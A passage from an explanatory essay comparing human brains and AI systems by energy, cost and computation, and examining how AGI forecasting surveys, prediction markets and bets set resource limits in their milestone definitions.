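| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Hausfather's average coding prompt | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.7 hours |
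| Hausfather's median session | 600 Wh | 30 hours | 7 hours |
| Hausfather's average day | 3,000 Wh | 150 hours | 34 hours |

None of these rows shows whether the person or the machine is more efficient, because that depends on how long a person would take to do the same work. If the machine uses E watt-hours and the human side runs at P watts, they tie when the work would take a person

$$T=\frac{E}{P}$$

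hours. A coding prompt that replaces a full day of programming uses slightly less energy than the programmer's brain. If it replaces ten minutes' work, it uses 45 times as much. Hausfather recorded what his prompts used but not how long he would have needed without them, so his figures alone can't settle the matter.

The time a person spends supervising the agent also counts. Claude at first doubled its estimate of Hausfather's token use by counting duplicate files, and he caught the mistake only because the numbers seemed too high. Suppose a prompt uses 150 Wh on a job that would take a person eight hours, or 160 Wh of brain energy. If the person spends two hours checking the result, the prompt has replaced only six hours of work, or 120 Wh, which is less than the machine used.

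### The energy of raising a person

At a summit in India in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question about AI's electricity use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He cited twenty years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy a trained model uses, and that AI had "probably" caught up by that measure.

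Altman is right that it would be unfair to count the energy used to train the model but not the energy used to raise a person. But the comparison he calls fair counts neither, so the twenty years of food don't affect his conclusion. The result depends on how long the person takes to answer. Altman has put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, which is what a brain uses in 61 seconds. The model probably uses less energy to write a polite letter of complaint, since most people need longer than a minute to write one. But a person can name the capital of France in a second, and the model uses about 60 times as much energy to do it. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, the figure also dates from before GPT-5, and a prompt to an agent can use hundreds of times more energy.

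At 87 watts, raising a person to age twenty would take about 15 MWh, though this is somewhat too high because children eat less than adults. By this estimate, training GPT-3 took as much energy as raising about 65 people. A model that millions of people use could easily do more work than 65 people, so counting upbringing may well favour AI, as Altman's remark suggests.

When an office gives a task to a model, the energy spent raising the worker has already been used, and the worker's brain keeps using energy, so the model's electricity adds to the total. Someone deciding whether to build a data centre should therefore count its whole demand and subtract almost nothing for the brains whose work it takes over. This reasoning does not apply to someone who only wants to know whether the brain or the model thinks more efficiently.

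Evolution is even harder to use as an argument for AI, because language models learn from text that people wrote. They too depend on the evolution of the human brain, and on the long history of people working things out and writing them down. If the energy used in both counts toward a person's total, some of it also counts toward the model's.

### Brain electricity against a retail price

When GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize compared the model's cost with what it had paid the human players. It then argued that most of their pay was for their time and willingness to take part, and that the energy their brains used was a closer proxy. A 20-watt brain uses 0.03 kWh in a 90-minute session, which would cost 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kWh. Spread over about nine games, that is 0.067 cents a game.

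The arithmetic is correct, but comparing 0.067 cents with Astra's $342 a game makes Astra look about 500,000 times as expensive. The $342 is a retail price that has to cover chips, buildings, staff, past research and perhaps profit, as well as electricity. The 0.067 cents leaves out the person's body, education and time, and nobody could hire a player for that amount.

A like-for-like comparison needs Astra's electricity use, which has not been disclosed but can be estimated very roughly. Hausfather says that a simple chat exchange uses about a thousand tokens, so 0.24 Wh per prompt is about 0.9 joules per token. At that rate, the nearly seven million output tokens that $342 would buy would take about 1.6 kWh, or 33 cents of electricity. That is roughly 500 times the energy a brain uses on a game. Astra may need several times more energy per token, and much of the money probably paid for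 re-reading. Even so, the electricity gap is clearly much smaller than 500,000 times. It is also much larger than the price gap, since Astra cost about 27 times what the players earned per game attempted, before bonuses.

The same method gives an idea of how much energy brute force used in 2024. The larger o3 run took about 57 million tokens per puzzle, or some 14 kWh at 0.9 joules each. A person who solves a puzzle in 30 seconds uses 0.17 Wh of brain energy, so o3 used around 80,000 times as much. Its electricity would still have cost less than $3, compared with the retail estimate of $4,560. (ARC Prize had put a person's energy at "mere cents" a puzzle. At 20 watts and $0.20 per kWh, it is about three thousandths of a cent.)

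### How much computing a brain does

Another approach is to compare computation in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Engineers can count these operations in a computer, but neurons do not add and multiply numbers in a standard format. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) therefore asked how much computing power would be enough for a machine to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might reach that level. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

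The first, which Carlsmith relied on most, models the brain's mechanisms. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. Each neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each, which gives

$$10^{13}\times 1\ \text{ to }\ 10^{15}\times 100\ \ =\ \ 10^{13}\ \text{ to }\ 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

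Modelling what determines whether each neuron fires gives about the same range. He thought it plausible that learning would also fit within that range and that slower chemical signals would add little. More detailed models of neurons would raise the total, while noise and redundancy in the brain could mean a machine needs less.

The second method takes the computing power a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. Carlsmith supposed that fully human-level recognition would need 100 times as much, and that the brain devotes between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity to the job, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called these inputs "very made-up". A similar calculation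 from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, gives 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on how much of the retina's work the model reproduces.

The third method uses Landauer's principle, a physical limit on how little energy it takes to erase a bit of information. Under this limit, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. This would be a firm ceiling if the brain worked by similar operations, but the brain may not work that way. Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more.

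The last method uses communication, or how quickly signals travel around the brain. AI Impacts estimated this speed and compared it with supercomputers, which typically perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each signal they pass in a standard test. This gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reported this estimate but did not vet it.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 at under 10%. These are judgements about a very unsettled science. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists higher estimates from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, ranging from 10^18 to 10^25. Much of the difference arises because Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at various levels of biological detail, while Carlsmith estimated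 only what is needed to match its performance.

This is why "equivalent to the brain" is ambiguous. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report uses the analogy of a steel bridge. You can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job, but there is no obvious number of bricks that the steel bridge is equivalent to. Nor can you tell from the steel bridge the fewest bricks a clever engineer would need. Similarly, an amount of computing power that would be enough to match the brain doesn't measure what the brain does or show the least a machine could use.

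These computing budgets can be converted into watts using the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, which is up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt according to Epoch AI.

| Computing budget | Where it comes from | Power on H100 chips | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | Bottom of the range from modelling mechanisms | 7 W | about a third |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | More likely than not enough | 710 W | 36 times |
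| 10^17 FLOP/s | Top of the range from modelling mechanisms | 71 kW | 3,600 times |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | Under 10% chance of needing more | 710 MW | 36 million times |

Chips rarely reach their maximum rate in practice, so the actual power draw would be higher, though newer chips are more efficient than the H100. Comparing a machine with the brain by energy use can give a very different result from comparing them by computing power. Frontier, once the world's fastest supercomputer, draws 21 megawatts, as much as a million brains. It performs about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would match only 1,700 brains if each performs 10^15 FLOP/s.

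This uncertainty makes computation a poor test of brute force. On the mechanistic range, a student's brain performs the equivalent of between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP during the 32,400 seconds of the Olympiad. If OpenAI announced that its gold-medal model had used 10^20 FLOP, nobody could say whether that was more or less than the student's brain used. Forecasters have nevertheless used brain estimates to predict when AI will reach human level, and Carlsmith's report was partly meant to inform such predictions. He warned that having enough hardware does not mean anyone knows how to write or train the software.

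### When a large gap matters

A machine that uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain draws 20 kilowatts, which costs $4 an hour at $0.20 per kWh. If it works as fast as a person who earns $20 an hour, the electricity is no reason to prefer the person. Its electricity would cost as much as that person's pay only if it drew about 5,000 times a brain's power, or 30,000 times for an engineer who earns $120 an hour. Even at the exaggerated figure of one megawatt for AlphaGo, the electricity would have cost only $200 an hour. A comment on the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency* makes the same argument, estimating that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the raw energy they use.

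The comparison also depends on speed, since a machine that takes ten times as long as the person would use $40 of electricity for each hour of the person's work. Chips and data centres can make a machine too expensive even if its electricity is cheap, so the total cost of the work is a better guide for an employer.

Energy becomes a more serious limit when there are many machines. A million of these 20-kilowatt machines would need 20 gigawatts, while a million brains need 20 megawatts, about as much as Frontier alone uses. Builders may have to wait for power stations and grid connections even if each machine would pay for itself. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. Carlsmith's estimates give some reason to doubt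 this. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, a thousand such systems on H100 chips would draw less than a megawatt. But nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, and if the higher estimates for a single brain are correct, the energy problem would be far worse.

Energy also matters when a machine has to carry its own power supply. A 100 Wh battery could run a machine that used 20 watts, about as much as the brain, for five hours, but it could run a 20-kilowatt machine for only 18 seconds. Energy parity would be a useful milestone for a robot that has to search a collapsed building without a radio link, because it would show that the robot could think as well as a person on a power supply it could carry.

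A machine could match the brain's energy use through better chips alone, so energy parity would not show that it thinks as a person does or that it has stopped using brute force. At Epoch AI's rate, with efficiency doubling every two years, a program that needs 1,000 times a brain's power today would in twenty years need about the same power as a brain. Its code would not have to change, and it would still examine every possibility it examines now.

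## How forecasters define milestones with and without resource limits

A forecasting question that compares people and machines can limit any of the resources involved, and the choice of limits can move the predicted date by years. Most published definitions either limit no resources or limit one or two of money, time, practice and computation. None of the definitions below limits energy.

### Surveys of AI researchers

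Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

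The word "cheaply" in the definition of HLMI limits money but no other resource. A machine that needs a billion practice runs can qualify if its work still costs less than a worker's. The limit applies to every task, so HLMI has not been reached if machines cost even slightly more than people on one task, however well they do it. The definition doesn't specify whether a machine's cost includes the cost of training it.

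The same surveys include a question about full automation of labour, meaning the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | after 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
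| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The numbers of respondents come from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) originally gave 2059 for the second survey, but a later correction to the data changed this to 2060. The latest dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, which notes that the answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

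Resource limits can't explain the gap between the two columns, because both definitions have the same cost clause. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, but they suggest that respondents may have thought about adoption when asked about occupations, or that thinking first about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, may have changed their answers.

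Another difference in wording had a large effect in 2023. Half of the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and their combined answers put it 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of HLMI by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. Forecasts can therefore differ by a decade or two even when forecasters agree about AI and about cost.

The surveys judge HLMI against human pay, but they use a different rule for 39 narrower tasks, such as songwriting and laundry-folding. Each of these tasks counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. That is close to an any-cost standard, limited only by what the richest laboratories can afford.

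Two of these tasks limit practice. One is to beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. DeepMind's DQN trained on each game for about 38 days of play, some 2,700 times as long. The other is to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. Lee Sedol has played roughly 50,000 games in his lifetime, according to the survey, and AlphaGo Zero trained on about a hundred times as many. Without that limit, a machine would have met the Go milestone in 2016.

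### Exam papers and hours of play

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has to decide whether each event has happened, so its definitions are more detailed. Its question now known as "weakly general AI" began as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, score 90% on questions about what pronouns refer to, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

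The last two conditions limit practice. The system must have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, although it may train on any amount of other mathematics. It must learn the Atari game in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. This limits the amount of play rather than the time elapsed, so a fast computer could finish in a few minutes. The limit is generous compared with the two hours of practice that DeepMind's professional tester had. The question does not limit money, computation or energy.

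The caps made sense for a system trained from scratch on a small, known dataset. They are awkward for a language model trained on much of the web, because its training data probably includes more than ten SAT exams and nobody has counted them. Applied strictly, the clause could exclude a model that would easily pass the exam even if its training data had included none.

The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, with a quarter of the probability before January 2026. By 26 July 2026, the site's list of questions showed a median of 23 August 2028, 16 months later, even though AI systems had improved a great deal in the intervening 11 months. Forecasters were probably allowing for the chance that nobody would run the required tests, or that a system would fail on a technicality.

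A harder Metaculus question asks about the first "general AI system". The prediction market Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria, which include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose the machine. The conversation limits time indirectly, because a machine that took a day to answer each message could not take part. The criteria also include a set of programming problems where only the first answer to each counts, which rules out generating many programs and using the tests to pick one. The Metaculus median was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 in July.

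Manifold's page gives an expected year of about 2036 for the same event. An expected year is an average, and a small chance that AI takes until 2080 raises an average much more than a median, so Manifold's users may not be more sceptical.

### Computing power at human speed

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded Metaculus, asked on the site how much computing power a machine would need to match human intelligence, assuming that someone builds one by 2075 (*How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, 2019). The machine has to run at a speed comparable to human thought. Without that condition the question would have no definite answer, because a computer a thousand times slower could do the same calculations by running a thousand times as long.

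*What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* had a median forecast of 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s from 122 forecasters, in a copy that seems to date from September 2024. The middle half of the distribution ran from 6.8 × 10^14 to 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a more than 60,000-fold range. Computing at the median rate would take about 114 kilowatts at the peak efficiency of Nvidia's H100, roughly 5,700 times the power of a brain. The question resolves on a published estimate accurate to within a factor of five, which may be difficult to obtain even after a machine replicates human mental capability.

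The page also links to a question about the price of an hour of thinking by the first emulated human brain. The forecast was about 18,700, presumably in dollars, which is roughly 150 times the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer. These forecasters therefore expected the any-cost standard to be met well before the human-cost standard.

### What an AI company would choose

Some forecasters care mainly about when AI will speed up AI research, and they define milestones by conditions inside a company. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), part of a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that lets a company run 30 agents for each of its research engineers on 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

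For example, a company with 300 research engineers that spends $10 billion a year on computing would have to be able to run 9,000 agents on $500 million a year. Since each agent is 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, together they could do the work of 270,000 such engineers, at about $1,850 a year per engineer replaced. This is far more than matching human engineers. However, the definition doesn't limit computing for training, and its limit on computing for running the agents grows with the company's budget. If the budget doubles, an agent that was too expensive to qualify as a superhuman coder may then qualify, even though the agent is the same.

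A 5% limit makes sense because a company also needs its chips for training and experiments. An AI coder that used all of them would leave none for running the programs it writes. AI 2027 published three forecasts in April 2025, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later switched to a simpler milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028, down from late 2029.

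This rule lies between the any-cost and human-cost standards. Suppose AI coders would produce $5 billion of value a year at a cost of $3 billion, while human engineers would produce $1.2 billion at a cost of $200 million. The company would keep the AI because it would gain $2 billion from AI and $1 billion from people, even though each dollar of value would cost 60 cents with AI and about 17 cents with people. AI could therefore pass this test by brute force while costing more than human labour for the same work, as long as the extra work was worth the price.

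The change of milestone makes the group's forecasts hard to compare over time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. The group attributed much of this delay to slower expected progress before full automation. The dates also refer to different milestones, since the new Automated Coder is defined by a company's preference and the old superhuman coder was defined by a fixed number of very fast agents.

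The evidence for a forecast can follow a different resource rule from the milestone being forecast. The group originally estimated the date of the Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. METR measures these by spending until a model's success rate stops rising. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concluded that it was unclear which finite time horizon, if any, would correspond to the milestone. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also consider AI companies' revenue, which depends on what customers will pay.

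Another milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that they all expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The blogger Zvi put the chance of reaching the researcher milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and complained that people who discuss "timelines" are often talking about different events.

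### Definitions with no limit

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Economically valuable" describes the work and doesn't limit how much the system can cost. A system that did most jobs better than people but cost ten times their wages would meet the definition, though few employers would want it.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2034. It treats adoption separately, using "diffusion gap" for the further time before AI does even half of knowledge work, and gives a 50% chance that the gap is shorter than ten years. Its explanation of the gap mentions regulation, training and the time it takes to release a system, but not price. If AGI were at first too expensive for most employers, the wait for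 cheaper AI would lengthen the diffusion gap without affecting the date of AGI.

In October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed. The poll is small, but that answer is not absurd under a definition that sets no limit on cost and does not require the system to perform every task.

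*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The survey counts a system as AGI only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a high standard of quality, but the headline definition sets no limit on price or time. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

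Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. If an expert thinks there is an 80% chance of that, and gives 2050 as the median date if it happens, then they think there is only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel will therefore look more optimistic than it is when compared with a survey that doesn't make the assumption.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks experts to predict what its panellists will say, which can differ from what will happen. In *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability but corrected it after criticism. If every panellist were certain that exactly 23% would say so, the probability of a majority saying so would be zero.

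### One set of puzzles, three dates

The original ARC-AGI puzzles, most of which o3 solved at great expense in 2024, show how much a resource limit can matter. Suppose three forecasters had predicted when an AI would score 85% on them, the threshold for ARC Prize's grand prize. The first set no limit, the second required the AI to cost no more than a person, and the third required it to use no more energy than a person's brain.

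| Rule | Limit per puzzle | When a machine met it |
|---|---|---|
| Any cost | None | December 2024 |
| Human cost, using ARC Prize's fee | $5 | By February 2026 |
| Human cost, using a wage of $20 an hour | 17 cents | Not met by February 2026 |
| Brain energy | 0.17 Wh | No known date |

The first forecaster's milestone was met when o3 scored 87.5%. The second forecaster's was met later, by February 2026 at the latest, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle. That was still above the 17-cent limit based on a $20 wage, so even two people who both wanted a human-cost rule could have disagreed about whether a machine had met it.

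The third forecaster has no date, because no company has published the energy used in a verified run. A rough calculation suggests that models were far from meeting the limit. A brain uses about 600 joules in 30 seconds. At 0.9 joules per token, the rough figure for ordinary chat, a model could use only about 670 tokens. The largest grids have 900 cells, so a model that used one token per cell would exceed the limit just by writing out the answer. If the limit were based on the energy used by the whole body, the model could use about 2,900 tokens, a twentieth of what o3 used in a single attempt.

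All three forecasters could have agreed in advance on every relevant fact, including how well each model would do and what it would cost.

### Why forecasts look further apart than they are

Two people who agree about AI can give different dates for a milestone because one of them includes the time it takes for costs to fall. If both expect a machine that can do a job in 2030 for 1,000 times a person's pay, and expect costs to fall fivefold a year, one can say 2030, when the machine can first do the job, and the other 2034, when it costs about as much as a person. If they expect costs to fall only 1.7-fold a year, the second date becomes 2043.

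The published forecasts cover a much wider range than that. The date in brackets is when forecasters gave the answer, where this is known.

| Milestone | Resource limits in its wording | Latest central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | What a company would prefer | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Automated Coder | What a company would prefer | mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | SAT exams in training, hours of play | August 2028 (July 2026) |
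| General AI, Metaculus | Length of conversation, attempts at programming problems | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs, Astral Codex Ten | None | 2034 |
| HLMI | Cheaper than human workers | 2042 (December 2024) |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | None in its headline terms | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |
| Full automation of labour | Cheaper than human workers | 2098 (December 2024) |

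Resource limits do not explain most of this spread. The institute's headline definition of AGI has no cost condition, yet its date is eight years later than the date for HLMI, which has one. The milestones also cover different amounts of work, from coding to every occupation, and different people answered at different times. If everyone had used the same resource rule, some gaps would be a few years smaller, but the rest would remain.

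Some of the disagreement is also about what AI will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites forecasts from the institute's panel on whether AI will, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of very hard mathematics problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. A proof is valid however much it costs to produce, so differing assumptions about cost are unlikely to explain that gap.

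### How an unstated limit becomes a dispute

Surveys can use vague terms because nobody has to decide whether the event has happened, but a bet has to be settled. Suppose two people had bet in 2023 on whether AI would "match humans" on the ARC puzzles by the end of 2024. One could have argued in good faith that it had, because o3 scored 87.5%, and the other that it had not, because o3 cost $4,560 a puzzle. They would have discovered only then that just one of them had assumed a limit on cost.

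A bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) avoided most of this problem. In 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, published their probabilities that an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. They adopted the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal that gave a machine the same 4.5 hours as students for each set of three problems and explicitly set no other limit on computation.

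Those terms settle the two questions people later argued about most. AlphaProof's silver-medal result in 2024 took two to three days, so it would have exceeded the time limit even with a higher score. The gold-medal scores of 2025 met the time limit, and it did not matter that the companies had not disclosed their hardware.

The bet was less clear about the Grand Challenge's other conditions. The challenge required open-source software, released before the contest, and proofs that a computer could check. The 2025 systems were unreleased and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The two men had referred loosely to these conditions as well as the time limits, so a bettor who wanted to avoid losing could have argued that the systems didn't qualify.

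Letting experts decide does not remove the problem. The author of the weakly general AI question and two AI experts of his choice vote on any disputed case. A related market, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, relied on agreement among "industry experts", and a commenter objected that such experts are biased. One trader bet against a yes outcome because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single unified system. A price that depends on such detailed terms is a weaker guide to how capable AI will be.

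Forecasters can state a resource limit briefly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated in March 2026 that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on large, easily checked software tasks. The estimate assumed a total budget for tokens and experiments of roughly what it would cost to have a person do the same work, so anyone who disputes it knows how much to spend when testing it.

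### Choosing a rule for the purpose

An any-cost rule is usually best for warning of dangerous abilities. An AI might be able to break into a hospital's computers for $50,000 per success, when a human specialist charges $20,000. It would not match the specialist under the human-cost standard, but a criminal who expects a $1 million ransom and can't find a willing specialist would still pay for the AI. The relevant limit is what an attacker can afford, which may be hundreds of millions of dollars for a government.

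A milestone meant as a warning still needs some conditions on the number of attempts and the feedback allowed. An attacker can often tell when a break-in has worked, so a test that allows a thousand attempts and checks each one is realistic. Someone trying to make a dangerous chemical may have no safe way to check a thousand recipes, so a test that used an answer key to pick out the right one would exaggerate the danger.

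For jobs and economic growth, the human-cost standard is the right one, since an employer has little reason to replace a worker with something more expensive. The AI's cost should include failed attempts and the time people spend checking its work. Growth also depends on how many copies of the AI the available chips can run.

For AI research inside a company, the AI Futures Project's test of what the company would prefer seems better than a comparison with wages. If faster research is worth billions of dollars, the company may choose to spend more on an AI than on its engineers.

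Energy limits suit questions about physical efficiency, such as whether a robot can carry its own power supply or how close chips are to the efficiency of the brain. They are a poor guide to employment because electricity costs so little compared with a worker. Limits on practice suit questions about learning and about work such as surgery, where a machine cannot learn by failing a million times.

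### The case against limits

A resource limit is useful only if people can check whether a system stayed within it. OpenAI and DeepMind did not disclose how much computation they used for their Olympiad medals, so a bet that capped computation would have had no clear winner. Estimates of what the larger o3 run cost also changed twice, so a question with a limit of $4,000 a puzzle could have resolved differently a year after the result came out.

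An organiser can time a contest, count submissions and read a public price list, and an independent tester can run the model and record the bill, as Epoch AI did with the Erdős problems. Training data, energy and the cost of unreleased models are much harder to check from outside the company. The practical objection is therefore strong against the SAT clause and a brain-energy rule, but much weaker against a cap on what a buyer pays for a public model.

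The other objection is that limits delay warnings. Under a human-cost rule, the milestone on the ARC puzzles would have come up to 14 months after a machine first reached the score. That delay is harmless for puzzles, but for an ability such as designing weapons, it could leave a government with over a year less to prepare. The delay would be longer if costs fell more slowly. HLMI would give an even later warning, because it requires machines to be cheaper at every task, including ones that pose no danger.

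An any-cost rule has the opposite fault of treating a $5 result like a $5 million one. Publishing the price with the result solves much of this, because how far the price must fall gives a rough idea of how long that will take. When warning matters, it is better to count the any-cost result as the milestone and record its price than to wait for the price to fall.

### What a good question would state

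A question writer can avoid most of these disputes by deciding in advance what resources the AI may use. The table shows how someone might have written a human-cost question about the ARC puzzles.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and pass mark | At least 85% on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
| Human comparison | Members of the public, paid $5 a puzzle |
| Money | At most $5 a puzzle at public prices on the day of the test, including discarded attempts |
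| Training | Its cost doesn't count |
| Time | At most one hour a puzzle |
| Attempts | Any number of drafts, but one submission per puzzle |
| Feedback | None on whether an answer is right |
| Practice | Any, except on the test puzzles themselves |
| Computation and energy | No separate limit |
| Eligible systems | Any that an outside tester can run |
| Evidence | A result that ARC Prize has verified |
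| Missing information | If there is no public price, the result doesn't count |
| Later corrections | Ignored after 30 days |

"No limit" is a good entry in such a table, as the Olympiad bet shows, because both sides then know that a huge computing bill doesn't excuse the loser from paying. The entry for missing information needs particular care, because if undisclosed spending means that a result doesn't count, a company can postpone the milestone by not reporting what it spent. That is tolerable in a question about prices but dangerous in one meant as a warning.

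A forecaster who wants both kinds of information can ask the question twice, once with the $5 limit and once with no spending limit or public-price requirement. The gap between the two median dates would show how long forecasters expect brute force to remain too expensive.
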